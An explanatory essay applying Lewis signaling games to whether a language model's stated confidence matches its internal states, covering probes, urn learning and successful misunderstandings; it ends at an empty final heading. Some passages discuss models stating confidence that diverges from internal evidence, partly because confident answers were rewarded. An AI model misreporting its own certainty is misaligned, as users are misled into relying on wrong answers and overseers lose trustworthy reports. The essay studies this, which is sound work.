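# When a machine and a human can agree on words for the machine's internal states

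## What is a signaling game, and how are a model and a person playing one?

A large language model is a program that writes text by predicting it piece by piece. It turns input into output through billions of arithmetic steps, and nobody can read the intermediate numbers the way they read a sentence. People who want to know about these inner workings depend largely on words. The model may write that it is unsure of an answer, or a second program may describe the numbers in English. Such words are useful only if they correspond to the states they seem to describe, and nothing guarantees that they do. A model could write "I'm certain" after every answer, right or wrong.

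Philosophers, economists and biologists have studied a simplified version of this problem, called the signaling game, for half a century. One player, the sender, observes the state of the world and sends a signal. The other player, the receiver, sees only the signal and chooses an act that affects them both. The signals have no meaning at first, so researchers have to explain how they acquire it.

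### Lewis's game

The philosopher David Lewis described signaling games in *Convention* (1969), a book about customs, including language, that people share without having agreed on them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) retells his example from the American Revolution. A sexton can see whether the British troops are staying put, coming by land or coming by sea, and he hangs zero, one or two lanterns in the belfry. Paul Revere sees only the lanterns, and he either goes home or warns people that the troops are coming by land or by sea. Both men want Revere's response to match what the troops are doing.

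Leave out the nights when the troops stay put, and the simplest version remains: two states, two signals, two acts. Suppose that land and sea are equally likely, and that both men get a payoff of 1 if Revere warns of the right route and 0 if he doesn't. A strategy for the sexton is a rule that fixes a number of lanterns for each state, and he has four of them. He can hang one for land and two for sea, do the reverse, always hang one, or always hang two. Revere has four as well: he can take one lantern for land and two for sea, do the reverse, always warn of land, or always warn of the sea. That makes sixteen pairs, with these average payoffs:

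| Sexton's rule | Revere: one = land, two = sea | Revere: one = sea, two = land | Revere: always land | Revere: always sea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land: one, sea: two | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Land: two, sea: one | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Always one | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Always two | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Two pairs score 1. Lewis called such a pair a signaling system: each state has its own signal, and each signal leads to the right act. Two other pairs score 0 because the sexton uses one code and Revere reads the opposite one. The remaining twelve score 1/2, which Revere could get by tossing a coin.

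Both signaling systems are equilibria, meaning that neither man can gain by changing his own rule while the other keeps his. Each would lose by it, since any change by one man alone cuts the payoff to 1/2 or 0. Shea, Godfrey-Smith and Cao (2017), in *Content in Simple Signalling Systems*, note that no other pair of rules in this game has that stricter property. Four other pairs are equilibria only in the weaker sense. In each of them, the sexton hangs the same number of lanterns every night and Revere gives the same warning every night, which is called total pooling. Neither man can improve the payoff alone, because Revere ignores the lanterns and the lanterns never vary, so it stays at 1/2 although both would prefer 1. Whether players who learn by trial and error ever leave total pooling depends on how they learn.

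Pooling also gives a higher payoff when one state is common. Skyrms (2008) explains in *Evolution of signalling systems with multiple senders and receivers* that a receiver who gets no information does best to pick the act that suits the most likely state. If the troops came by sea on nine nights out of ten, Revere could warn of the sea every time, without looking at the belfry, and get an average payoff of 0.9.

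With three states, the signals can also carry only some of the information. If the sexton hangs no lantern when the troops stay put and one lantern when they move, whether by land or by sea, Revere knows when they are coming but has to guess the route. If he always guesses land, he acts rightly in two of the three states. Provided he would also read two lanterns as land, neither man can do better by changing only his own strategy, so this is an equilibrium with partial pooling. Much human talk about confidence looks similar. For example, people say "I think so" for anything from a slight lean to near certainty.

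If we start with the code in the table that pairs one lantern with land and swap "one" and "two" in both the sexton's rule and Revere's, we get the table's other signaling system, with the same payoffs. Skyrms (2008), in *Signals*, treats this symmetry as the reason why meaning in Lewis's game is purely conventional. Three states with three signals allow six perfect codes, and *n* states with *n* signals allow *n*!, all equally good. An onlooker could not work out from a complete record of the payoffs, a 1 for every night, whether two lanterns meant the sea. Which code a pair ends up with depends on its history, such as an early accident, a precedent, or a word from a third party. Lewis, who wrote that "words might be used to mean almost anything," defined convention so that a regularity qualifies only if some other regularity could have done the same job.

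### The numbers inside a model

To put a language model in the sexton's place, we have to say what its states are. The model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it computes a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers, and then recomputes that vector at each of many layers, using the vectors of the tokens before it. The vector for one token at one layer is called an activation. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a page from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, likens activations to neural activity in a brain, in that they hold what the model is working with and are hard to decode.

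A single number in the list may not stand for anything on its own, so researchers look for patterns across the whole list. They often use a linear probe, which is a weighted sum of the numbers, with the weights fitted to predict something the researchers already know, such as whether the model's answer was right.

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) applied such probes to Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, on multiple-choice questions. The experimenters took the activations at the last token before the answer, when the model has processed the question and all the options. A probe on these activations accounted for 58 percent of the variation in a calibrated measure of the model's confidence, and 39 percent of the variation in the confidence the model stated in words. At the end of the question, before the options appeared, the same method found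 almost nothing. So something like "probably wrong" seems to be present in the activations before the model answers, and it seems to come from processing the options.

### The game between model and user

Here the state is the model's internal state, either "probably wrong" or "probably right". The signal is a word, "unsure" or "sure". The act is the user's choice to check the answer or rely on it. Checking scores 1 when the state is "probably wrong", and relying scores 1 when it is "probably right". The other two combinations score 0, because relying on a bad answer leads to an error and checking a good one wastes time.

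If the two states are equally likely, every cell of the table applies here too. Two codes earn 1. In one, the model writes "unsure" when it is probably wrong, and the user checks when they see that word. In the other, the model writes "unsure" when it is probably right, and the user has learned to check when they see "sure". If the model always writes "sure" and the user ignores the word, the result is total pooling. When the state is "probably right" nine times in ten, that user can rely on every answer and still earn 0.9, so better words could add at most 0.1.

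A signaling game needs only a rule that maps states to signals and another that maps signals to acts, so it doesn't assume that the model intends anything. Skyrms stresses that the framework works just as well where no plausible account of mental life is available, such as in bacteria.

Still, the new game differs from Lewis's in four ways.

By morning, Revere knows which route the troops took, but the user never sees the model's internal state. Checking an answer shows only whether the answer was wrong, and some answers are right even when the state behind them is "probably wrong." Suppose that the state matches the truth of the answer 80 percent of the time. Even with a flawless code between model and user, the user would rely on a wrong answer or check a right one in one case out of five. The match was far looser in the Gemma experiments, where the activations separated right answers from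 wrong ones with a score of only 0.59 (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). Researchers can store the activations and probe them later, but a probe provides only indirect evidence about the state. *Not One Belief* (2026), which reviews work of this kind, cautions that a probe can learn the task itself instead of revealing what the activations encode.

Another difference is that the words already have meanings. "Unsure" was an English word before language models existed, and the user already knows it. Only one of the two perfect codes agrees with English, so the two aren't interchangeable even before play begins. Lewis later gave an account of what it is for a population to use a language. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, there is a convention of truthfulness and trust, in which speakers try to avoid sentences that are untrue in the language and hearers believe what they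 hear. A model trained on human writing starts out near that usage, which is a large advantage over starting with two lanterns. But nobody coined these words to describe activations, and they may fit them poorly. *Truth and Deception* (2026) presents an economic model of a sender with an imperfect language, which includes a random gap between what the sender knows and what the language can express. Holding the sender more strictly to that language makes its reports less biased, but also passes more of the random gap on to the receiver.

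Lewis's players choose their strategies by reasoning about each other in a situation they both understand. A model's strategy instead comes from training, in which a developer adjusts the network's weights step by step so that high-scoring outputs become more frequent. The theory can still cover training. Shea and colleagues treat evolution, learning and rational choice as one family of processes, in which the consequences of behavior feed back and reshape the rules on both sides. But the feedback comes from a different source. In Lewis's game, the receiver's act rewards both players. A model's scores depend on what its developers decided to reward, and the person who later reads "sure" and skips the check may have had no part in the scoring. If confident-sounding answers scored well, the interests of sender and receiver already differ to some degree.

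Finally, the sender may lack access to its own state. The rules of Lewis's game guarantee that the sexton can see the troops, but a network may compute the word "unsure" without using the numbers that amount to "probably wrong". *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) fitted one probe to the model's accuracy and another to its stated confidence. The probes accounted for 55 and 85 percent of the variation, respectively, but their directions were at right angles, so shifting an activation along one leaves its position along the other unchanged. The paper concludes that the model probably represents its chance of being right separately from the confidence it will state. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* offers a milder reading, in which stated and calibrated confidence are both lossy readouts of one richer state. The two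 readings would call for different repairs, but in both, the model's words omit some information about its state. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) also supports this, since probes on the activations did better than the models' stated confidence in all three of its subject areas.

Suppose the sexton in Lewis's example is looking through fog. If he identifies the right route on 70 percent of nights, no code can give an average payoff above 0.7, however well he and Revere have agreed on it. If he sees only fog, the maximum is 1/2.

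### Informative, shared and truthful signals

Payoffs measure how well the players do. To measure how closely the signals follow the states, theorists use mutual information, the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Freeborn (2025), in *Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games*, gives the formula for states *s* and messages *m*:

I(S; M) = Σ P(s, m) · log₂ [ P(s | m) / P(s) ]

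The sum runs over all combinations of state and message. P(s, m) is the probability that the two occur together, P(s) is the probability of the state before the message arrives, and P(s | m) is its probability afterwards. In a signaling system with two equally likely states, each message raises the probability of its state from 1/2 to 1, so the ratio P(s | m)/P(s) is 2 and its logarithm to base 2 is 1. The two combinations that occur have probability 1/2 each, so the sum is 1 bit, which is enough to settle a question with two equally likely answers. Under total pooling, the message changes none of the probabilities, so the ratio is always 1, its logarithm is 0, and the sum is 0 bits.

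In between, a sender conveys less information than one might expect. A sender who uses the right word nine times in ten, in both states, conveys 0.53 bits, and one who does so seven times in ten conveys only 0.12.

A signal is informative when this quantity is above zero. The formula doesn't include the receiver's rule, so a signal can be informative even when the receiver responds to it wrongly. In the table's cells with payoff 0, the sexton's lanterns track the troops perfectly and carry a full bit, but Revere gives the wrong warning every night. Skyrms uses this case to show that transmitting information depends on more than the quantity of information in the signal. The same could happen with a model. A researcher might find that the word "unsure" correlates perfectly with a pattern of activations, but that pattern might be the model's "probably right" state. The word would be as informative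 as possible, yet users who read it as ordinary English would check the good answers and rely on the bad ones.

That case lacks shared meaning, which requires the sender's use of the word and the receiver's interpretation to pick out the same state. Shea and colleagues capture much of this with what they call functional content. A signal has functional content only at an equilibrium that some selection process maintains, and its content is the state that explains why the receiver's response to the signal benefits both sides. In a two-state signaling system, functional content and information coincide. When the sender and receiver use opposite codes, the signals still carry information but have no functional content.

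Truthfulness is a property of a single report. A report is truthful if the state on that occasion matches what the receiver will understand the words to mean. Lewis remarks that a man lying in Welsh is still using Welsh, although he violates its convention. He can lie only because his hearers take the words in their usual sense. A report can also be truthful without conveying information. A model that writes "unsure" after every answer reports truthfully whenever its answer is probably wrong, but its reports convey 0 bits.

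A good outcome also doesn't show that the report was true. Dassiou and Glycopantis (2013) worked through Lewis's game as a decision tree and found that a correct action does not always result from a truthful signal. For example, if a model writes "sure" about an answer that is probably wrong, a user who checks everything will still do the right thing.

Truthfulness depends on what the receiver will understand, so the same sentence can be truthful to one reader and false to another. For example, a model might say "fairly sure" when its answers are wrong about half the time. Someone who has noticed this over a year of working with the model takes the phrase to mean a roughly even chance and checks a reference book, while a newcomer takes it in its usual English sense and relies on the answer.

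## When both sides want to be understood, does a clear code always emerge?

If the sexton and Revere could meet beforehand, they would agree on a code. It is harder to explain how two players could arrive at one without a shared language. Lewis thought that one code would often stand out. In his example, someone who finds a patch of quicksand warns later travelers by planting a scarecrow in it up to the chest. Huttegger (2007), in *Evolution and the Explanation of Meaning*, objects that this assumes part of what it should explain, since travelers have to see the scarecrow as a stand-in for themselves before it can warn them.

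English gives a model and its user such a code to start from, except for internal states that have no settled English word. Theorists study the worst case, in which no code stands out and the players learn only from their successes and failures. In 1996 Skyrms called the emergence of meaning in such games "a moral certainty", meaning that it was practically certain. He later wrote in *Evolution in Lewis Signaling Games* that he was wrong. The claim holds for two equally likely states, but it can fail when there are more states or when one state is rare.

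### Learning with urns

The simplest learning rule works with balls in urns. The sexton has one urn for land and one for sea, each holding balls marked "one" or "two". Revere has one urn for one lantern and another for two, each holding balls marked "land" or "sea". Every urn starts with one ball of each kind. Each night, the sexton draws a ball from the urn for the route the troops are taking and hangs that many lanterns. Revere draws from the urn for the number of lanterns he sees and gives the warning on the ball. Each man then puts his ball back and, only if the warning was right, adds another of the same kind to the same urn.

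The more often a choice has succeeded, the more likely the player is to repeat it. The players don't have to reason about each other or even know that they are playing a game.

At first every draw is a coin toss, so the warning is right half the time. Suppose that on the first night the troops come by land, the sexton hangs one lantern, and Revere warns of land. The sexton's land urn now holds two "one" balls and one "two" ball. Revere's one-lantern urn holds two "land" balls and one "sea" ball. The other two urns are unchanged. On the second night, the chances are:

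| Troops | Lanterns | Chance of this signal | Chance of the right warning | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land | One | 2/3 | 2/3 | 4/9 |
| Land | Two | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| Sea | One | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Sea | Two | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 |

The products add up to 37/36. Each route has a probability of 1/2, so the chance of a right warning is half that sum, 37/72, or about 0.514. The gain is small because the chance has risen to 11/18 if the troops come by land but fallen to 5/12 if they come by sea. Revere now tends to read one lantern as land, while the sexton still hangs one lantern for the sea half the time.

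Argiento, Pemantle and colleagues (2009), in *Learning to signal*, derived the chance of success for any contents of the urns. Let *a* and *b* be the numbers of "one" and "two" balls in the sexton's land urn, and *c* and *d* the same numbers in his sea urn. Revere's urns always hold matching numbers, because both men add balls on the same nights. The chance of success is then

1/2 + (*ad* − *bc*)² / [2(*a* + *b*)(*c* + *d*)(*a* + *c*)(*b* + *d*)]

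After the first success, *a* is 2 and the others are 1, so the fraction is 1/72. The fraction is never negative, so the pair's chance of success never drops below one half.

The sign of *ad* − *bc* shows which code the pair is leaning toward. It is positive if one lantern tends to mean land, negative if it tends to mean the sea, and zero if the lanterns carry no information about the route. Argiento and colleagues showed that this lean, measured relative to the total number of balls, grows on average in whichever direction it already has. Random draws tip a perfectly balanced pair toward one code, and learning then tends to strengthen that lean. From this they proved that, under this rule and with two equally likely states, the success rate approaches 1 with probability 1, so the players do not end up in total pooling. Each of the two codes emerges half the time.

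### Three states can get stuck

The proof doesn't extend to three states, three signals and three acts. When Argiento and colleagues simulated that game, the players sometimes reached partial pooling, but learning was so slow that the researchers couldn't tell whether these codes were permanent or would eventually become clear ones.

For example, suppose all three states are equally likely and one lantern means, as in the earlier code, that the troops are moving, by land or by sea. This time, the sexton hangs either none or two at random when the troops stay put. Revere goes home if he sees none or two. If he sees one, he warns of land or of sea at random. He is always right when the troops stay put and right half the time when they move, so he is right 2/3 of the time overall. A perfect code would convey log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. Here, one lantern appears on two nights out of three and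 leaves one bit of uncertainty about the route, so the signals convey log₂ 3 − 2/3, or about 0.92 bits.

The players have enough signals for a perfect code, but they use two signals for one state and one signal for the other two. Suppose the sexton alone tries to fix this by hanging no lanterns on quiet nights, one for land and two for sea. Revere still takes two lanterns to mean that all is quiet, so he fails every time the troops come by sea. He is right half the time when they come by land, and the average payoff drops from 2/3 to 1/2. If Revere alone starts to read two lanterns as sea and one as land, he gives a false alarm on half of the quiet nights and does no better overall when the troops move, so the average again drops to 1/2. Barrett and Zollman (2008), in *The Role of Forgetting in the Evolution and Learning of Language*, use the sender's half of this argument to show why the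 players are stuck.

The earlier version was easier to escape, because the sexton never hung two lanterns and Revere always guessed land when he saw one. The sexton could start hanging two for the sea without losing anything, since Revere never got the sea right. Revere could also learn to read two lanterns as the sea without losing anything, because the signal had no other use. But if Revere guesses the sea even some of the time, the sexton loses those successes by changing the signal, so having an unused signal is not always enough for the players to escape.

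*Reinforcement learning in signaling game* (Hu, Skyrms and Tarrès, 2011) proves that players can settle on an imperfect code. The proof covers urn learning with any number of equally likely states and any number of signals. The average payoff keeps rising in expectation and eventually settles, but not always at the maximum. A state may end up with several synonyms, or several states may share one signal. The players have a positive probability of reaching any code in which a state with synonyms shares none of them with another state.

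In these patterns, the success rate is the number of groups divided by the number of states. Hu and colleagues give an example that reaches 80 percent of the best possible payoff. Five states and five signals give that figure if two states share one signal, one state has two signals, and the other two have one each, which makes four groups for five states. They remark that most common languages have such flaws.

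A language model could end up in the same position. Suppose its three states are "probably right", "could go either way" and "probably wrong". It might write "fairly confident" in either of the first two and alternate between "doubtful" and "unlikely" in the third. Its users would see three expressions and might reasonably assume that they meant three different things.

The same trap exists when populations evolve instead of two players learning. The usual model is the replicator dynamics, in which a strategy spreads if it does better than the population's average. Pawlowitsch (2008), in *Why evolution does not always lead to an optimal signaling system*, worked out which codes can resist small changes in this model. They include codes with synonyms and codes with ambiguous signals. Huttegger agrees that partial communication can evolve, but adds that it can be undone by neutral drift, meaning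 random changes between strategies that do equally well. In the belfry, the sexton's choice between hanging none and hanging two on quiet nights makes no difference to anyone, so it could drift until he hardly ever hung two.

The theorems don't establish how often players get stuck, but simulations give an idea. Skyrms reports that 4.7 percent of simulated populations with three states ended in partial pooling. Players who learn with urns get stuck more often. In the 1,000 runs of a million rounds each that Barrett and Zollman report for each size of game, players failed to reach an efficient code in 9.6 percent of runs with three states, 21.9 percent with four, and 59.4 percent with eight. The failed codes were still far better than guessing. Failed runs with three states approached a success rate of 2/3, and most failed runs with eight states ended between 0.75 and 0.875. The problem is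 easy to miss in practice, because a pair who understand each other three times out of four may see no reason to look for a flaw in their words.

### Why rare states lose their words

In all of these results the states are equally likely. If one state is much more common than the other, a clear code may not emerge even with only two states. In simulations of urn learners by Argiento and colleagues, the receiver sometimes ended up ignoring the signal and always choosing the act for the more common state.

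In the earlier example, the model's state is "probably right" nine times in ten, so its user earns 0.9 by relying on every answer. If the model writes "sure" or "unsure" at random, a user who starts relying on "sure" and checking after "unsure" will do the right thing only half the time and earn 0.5. If the two states were equally likely, the user would lose nothing by acting on the words, since ignoring them would also earn 0.5. Skyrms uses this comparison to explain why evolution can get stuck in total pooling when the odds are uneven.

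We can also calculate how reliable the messages must be before users benefit from listening. Let *q* be the share of messages that follow a perfect code, and let the rest be random. A user who listens earns *q* + (1 − *q*)/2, which is more than the 0.9 earned by ignoring the messages only if *q* is above 0.8. If the common state occurs 99 times in 100, *q* has to be above 0.98. So a model that gradually improves at signaling a rare state may have to be almost perfect before users have any reason to listen.

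A clear code is easier to reach when a model writes "sure" after every answer than when it writes "unsure" at random. If "unsure" has never appeared, a user does no worse by being ready to check when it does, and the model does no worse by starting to use it for bad answers. Users who have already seen many empty warnings are harder to persuade to check. Skyrms makes the same point about populations, where total pooling is unstable if all senders use the same signal but can persist if some always send one signal and others always send the other.

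Urn learning makes the problem worse because failures don't change the urns. A receiver who always picks the act that suits the common state is usually right, and each success adds another ball for that act, whatever the signal was. Barrett and Zollman point out that nothing in the rule undoes these habits, and they credit Huttegger with describing the effect in populations.

Pooling can be even more stable when signaling and listening carry small penalties. In an example from Skyrms, the rarer of two states occurs a third of the time, sending one of the signals lowers the sender's payoff by 0.3, and listening lowers the receiver's by 0.1. If the sender uses the penalized signal only for the rare state and the receiver listens, each nets 0.9 on average. If the sender always sends the other signal and the receiver doesn't listen, each gets only 0.67. This worse outcome is still a strict equilibrium,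 because a player who changes strategy alone takes a penalty and gains nothing. Writing a careful caveat and reading it both take effort, so something similar could happen between a model and its users even if they want exactly the same thing.

Skyrms finds some comfort in losses being smallest where pooling is most likely. If a state occurs once in a hundred cases, players who ignore it still succeed 99 percent of the time. Mutual information also gives little weight to rare states. A perfect word for a state with a probability of 1/10 conveys 0.47 bits on average, and one for a state with a probability of 1/100 conveys only 0.08 bits. A developer who measured a model's vocabulary by its average success or average information would hardly notice that a word for a rare state was missing.

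But this comfort depends on every mistake being equally bad. Predators are rare, as Skyrms notes, but ignoring them is still a bad strategy. If the common state is nine times as likely but the right act in the rare state is worth nine times as much, both acts have the same expected value (0.9 × 1 = 0.1 × 9). A receiver without information then has no reason to prefer either act, and signaling can get started as it does with equal odds. For a model's rare internal states, such as one that comes before a dangerous mistake, the rewards in training therefore have to reflect the stakes. If the scoring treats every answer alike, the pressure to develop a separate word for that state is weak.

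### Changing how the players learn

Most of the remedies add some randomness or remove some memory. In the population models, the randomness comes from mutation, which gives a small share of each generation's offspring a random strategy. Skyrms reports that Josef Hofbauer and Simon Huttegger analyzed the two-state game and found that a little mutation makes total pooling unstable as long as the more common state has a probability below about 0.78. Above that, populations can still get stuck, but if receivers mutate twice as often as senders, pooling is unstable whatever the probabilities of the states. In the game between model and user, receiver mutation would correspond to users occasionally testing a word they have learned to ignore. For three equally likely states, there is no full analysis, but simulations with mutation rates of 1 percent and 0.1 percent always ended near a signaling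 system.

Populations also do better when players tend to meet others with the same strategy. In one of Skyrms's examples, the states have probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8, and half of the population uses each of two pooling strategies. The population stays stuck if encounters are random. Pooling becomes unstable once players are deliberately matched with their own type about 45 percent of the time and matched at random otherwise. A few players who share a good code then meet each other often enough to benefit from it.

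For individual learners, the smallest change to the urns is to punish failure. Barrett and Zollman had both players add two balls after a success and remove one after a failure. In the eight-state game, this raised the share of runs that reached the highest band of success rates from 41 to 89 percent.

They also tested three rules that involve forgetting. One comes from psychology and lets players get used to a certain payoff, so that anything lower feels like a punishment. Monkeys trained with bananas, for example, became less accurate when they got lettuce instead. The rule also makes old experience fade slowly. With settings estimated from human players, the average success rate in the three-state game was only 0.82, because each result changed the weights of choices the player hadn't made as well as the one they had. When results didn't affect the choices not made, the average rose to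 0.995 and only 0.3 percent of runs failed.

Under the same rule, moderate forgetting helps players learn to distinguish rare states. Barrett and Zollman gave three states the probabilities 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. A code that lumps the two rare states together already succeeds at a rate of 0.9, so they counted any run below 0.93 as a failure. When players forgot 0.1 percent of their accumulated weights per round, 36 percent of runs failed. At 1 percent, none did, and the average success rate was 0.986. Faster forgetting also prevented failures, but the code became less exact because players lost the experience that would have made their words precise. At 30 percent per round, the average fell to 0.937.

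Another rule averages each new payoff with the old weight and favors the option with the higher weight. With the strongest preference and almost no memory, all 1,000 simulated runs with three states reached a signaling system. With the weakest preference tested, none did, however much or little the players remembered, because they chose too randomly to settle on one.

The rule that requires the least memory is called win-stay/lose-randomize. A player who succeeds does the same thing the next time that state or signal comes up, and a player who fails picks a new response at random. Barrett and Zollman proved that this leads to a signaling system with probability approaching 1, for any equal number of states, signals and acts, and however likely each state is, provided that every state sometimes occurs. If two states share a signal, the receiver must get at least one of them wrong, and the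 sender may then happen to pick an unused signal for it. A series of such random changes can give every state its own signal, and further changes can correct the receiver's responses one by one. Once the code is perfect, the players never fail, so they never change it.

Players need to choose at random after a failure. If they always switch instead, the two-state game cycles forever unless it starts at a perfect code.

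Under win-stay/lose-randomize, a single error can break up a perfect code. Both players respond by changing, which causes more failures and then more changes. A model and its user can't avoid such errors, because the user judges the words by whether the answer was right, and some rounds look like failures even under a flawless code. The players need enough memory to average out this noise but enough forgetting to leave a bad code, so the right amount of memory depends on how reliable the feedback is.

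### Learning the message without learning its parts

Even players who reach a perfect code may have learned less than it seems. Human language is compositional, which means that the meaning of a message follows from the meanings of its parts and how they are combined. A person who knows "red dress" and "blue suit" can therefore work out "red suit". Freeborn asks whether the receivers in signaling games understand messages this way.

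The test case has two senders and four equally likely states: a professor is wearing a red dress, a blue dress, a red suit or a blue suit. One sender reports the garment and the other reports the color. In the standard model, the receiver has a separate urn for each pair of words. Once the players have learned the code, every pair conveys 2 bits and the receiver is always right.

Suppose the second sender replaces "red" with "rouge", a word the receiver has never seen. A person would still understand "dress" and miss only the color. The standard receiver has no urn for "dress, rouge" and has to guess among all four outfits. Half the messages contain the new word and lose both bits, so the average loss is 1 bit. A receiver who understood "dress" by itself would lose only the color bit in those messages, or half a bit on average. Freeborn agrees with earlier critics that the standard receiver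 never learned the separate words.

He then builds two receivers that do lose only about half a bit. One, which he calls minimalist, has an urn for each word instead of each pair, and adds a ball to both words' urns after a success. After "red" and "dress", half of the accumulated weight favors the red dress, a quarter the blue dress and a quarter the red suit. If the receiver chose in proportion to these weights, it would be wrong half the time. Freeborn therefore adds a function that exaggerates the differences, so that the receiver nearly always chooses the option with the most weight.

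The other receiver, the generalist, learns about single words and combinations together, and reaches a perfect code as often as the standard one. If it treats every combination that contains the new word "rouge" as completely unknown, it loses a full bit, like the standard receiver. It loses half a bit only if it assumes that "rouge" doesn't affect what it knows about the old words.

One objection to both designs is that the receiver still acts on the whole message. Freeborn accepts this but replies that what matters is how the receiver gets from the parts to the act, and whether it can still use one part when another is missing. He also cites experiments in which human learners quickly picked up codes with reusable parts, so the difficulty comes from simple learning rules, not from people.

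As long as the vocabulary stays the same, the success rate doesn't show whether a listener has learned the parts of a phrase or only the phrase as a whole. A monitoring program that learned to respond correctly to a model's "unsure of the date" and "unsure of the name" might have learned each phrase as a single label. If the model then wrote "unsure of the place", the program might not respond correctly, while a person would know at once which part of the answer to check.

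## Can two parties cooperate perfectly and still mean different things?

The sexton only hangs lanterns, and Revere only reads them. If no warning fails, their rules fit each other and their code is perfect. Most speakers, though, both report what they see and act on what others report. Two such speakers can do this without a mistake even when the same word has opposite meanings depending on which of them uses it.

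In *Successful Misunderstandings*, Kondylidis, Yaman and colleagues (2025) produced such pairs in a computer simulation. To model people and machines that perceive the world very differently, they put the sender and the receiver in separate rooms. In each round, the sender sees red or green and sends a word to the receiver, who then opens or closes a switch. Both receive the same reward, 1 for the right act and −1 for the wrong one. The sender never sees the act, the receiver never sees the color, and neither knows which act suits which color. Over many rounds, each agent plays both roles.

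Each agent learns by keeping running totals of its rewards. For each word, it keeps a total for each color it saw when sending the word and for each act it performed when receiving it. After each round, it adds the reward, which is negative after a failure, to the total for what it just did. A sender that sees red considers only words with a higher total for red than for green, and invents a word if there are none. It chooses among the words it considers with a softmax function, which turns totals into probabilities and favors the higher ones. A receiver chooses between the two acts in the same way. Agents also choose at random with a probability that falls from 20 percent to zero over the first 5,000 rounds, and they forget words they haven't used in their last 20 rounds.

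This rule doesn't connect an agent's two sets of totals, so an agent can learn to send a word for red without learning to interpret it as red when another agent sends it.

### A pair that never fails

Suppose that two people, Ann and Ben, play this game. Unknown to both, red calls for opening the switch and green for closing it. After some practice they use two words, "ba" and "di", as follows:

| Sender | Color | Word | What the receiver does | What the sender would do on hearing that word | Reward |
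|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Red | ba | Ben opens | Close | 1 |
| Ann | Green | di | Ben closes | Open | 1 |
| Ben | Red | di | Ann opens | Close | 1 |
| Ben | Green | ba | Ann closes | Open | 1 |

Every round succeeds, but Ben opens the switch when Ann says "ba", and Ann would have closed it if she had heard that word. Kondylidis and colleagues measure this with "intent met", the share of rounds in which the sender would have responded to the word as the receiver did. For Ann and Ben it is zero. A round that earns the reward without meeting the sender's intent is a "successful misunderstanding".

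The mismatch can also give both players the same false belief about the switch, even though they never fail. Ann connects "ba" with red when she speaks and with closing when she listens. If she assumes that Ben uses the word as she does, she will conclude that red calls for closing. Ben will conclude the same from "di".

Ann and Ben can fairly be described as having two perfect one-way codes that use the same sounds. When Ann speaks to Ben, "ba" goes with red and leads to the act that suits red, so it has the functional content that Shea and colleagues require. When Ben speaks to Ann, "ba" goes with green and leads to the act that suits green. Neither misunderstands the other, which is why the rewards can't reveal a problem. But the pair lacks a single meaning for "ba" that anyone else could learn.

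### Why a third player matters

To see whether such codes would survive contact with others, Kondylidis and colleagues ran each experiment in two phases of 10,000 rounds. In the first phase, the agents practiced with a fixed set of partners. In the second, they met new ones. The researchers repeated each experiment 1,000 times and got these averages:

| First phase | Reward | Intent met | Second phase | Reward at the end | Intent met at the end |
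|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two agents | 1.00 | 0.49 | A third joins | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Three agents, all interacting | 0.99 | 0.98 | A fourth joins | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Three agents, two of whom never meet | 0.99 | 0.50 | All interact | 0.71 | 0.69 |

The figure of 0.49 for pairs is an average of mostly extreme results. In about 40 percent of the runs the sender's intent was nearly always met, and in another 40 percent it hardly ever was. The code from Ann to Ben and the code from Ben to Ann develop separately, and each can take either of two forms, so they match about half the time.

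The mismatch appears when Carl joins Ann and Ben. Ann says "ba" when she has seen red, and Ben says it when he has seen green. The simulated agents don't keep separate records for different speakers, so Carl can respond to "ba" in only one way and will fail with one of them. He has the same trouble when he speaks, because Ann and Ben respond to "ba" differently. Three players make six combinations of speaker and listener. If Carl settles on one way of speaking and one way of listening, four of the six succeed and two fail, for an average reward of 1/3. If half of all runs end this way and the other half reach 1, the overall average is 2/3. The trios whose members had been kept apart finished close to that, at 0.71. Pairs joined by a newcomer recovered somewhat better, to 0.80.

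The code is hard to repair because any change that helps with one partner hurts with another. If Ann starts to read "ba" as Carl uses it, she misreads Ben. Two players would have to change together, as in the partial pooling of the previous section. The learning rule probably makes repair harder. By the second phase the agents have stopped choosing at random, and the older ones have thousands of successes in their totals. They forget words that have fallen out of use, but not old successes with words they still use. The steady forgetting that freed Barrett and Zollman's players from bad codes might help here too.

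If Carl plays from the start, the mismatch can't last. He hears both Ann and Ben and has one response to "ba", so they both succeed with him only if they say it for the same color. The same is true of each listener, so all three players have to speak alike. Ann has to respond correctly to Ben and Carl, who now use "ba" as she does, so when she hears it she picks the color she would say it for. This assumes that everyone uses the same two words. If each player had a separate vocabulary, nothing would determine how players interpret their own words. The extra demands slow the players down at first. After 100 rounds, trios had an average reward of 0.36, compared with 0.60 for pairs.

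Three players can cooperate perfectly and still mean different things if two of them never play together. Suppose Ann and Ben each play only with Carl. They have to speak alike, because Carl hears them both, and they have to listen alike, because both hear only Carl. But a word can still mean one thing when they say it and another when they hear it. Kondylidis and colleagues found a similar result when they split four agents into two pairs and let each agent play only with members of the other pair. The agents earned the full reward, but in about half the runs they did so through successful misunderstandings. Members of the same pair used words more alike than the population as a whole did (an alignment score of 0.86 against 0.64), even though they had never communicated with each other. Once all the agents could interact, the average reward was 0.68.

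Kondylidis and colleagues conclude that shared interpretations require at least three agents who all interact. They found the same result with uneven payoffs and with three states and three acts. They suggest temporarily adding a third agent to make sure that two agents share a code. In a larger population, three agents who succeed with one another in every situation can serve as a test team, and any agent who succeeds with one of them shares their code.

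The same reasoning suggests another remedy. Suppose Ann sees red, leaves herself a note that reads "ba", and later has to set the switch using only the note. She closes it and loses a point. If she had to act on her own notes often enough, her speaking and listening would come to match, and Ben would then have to match them too.

### One person and one model

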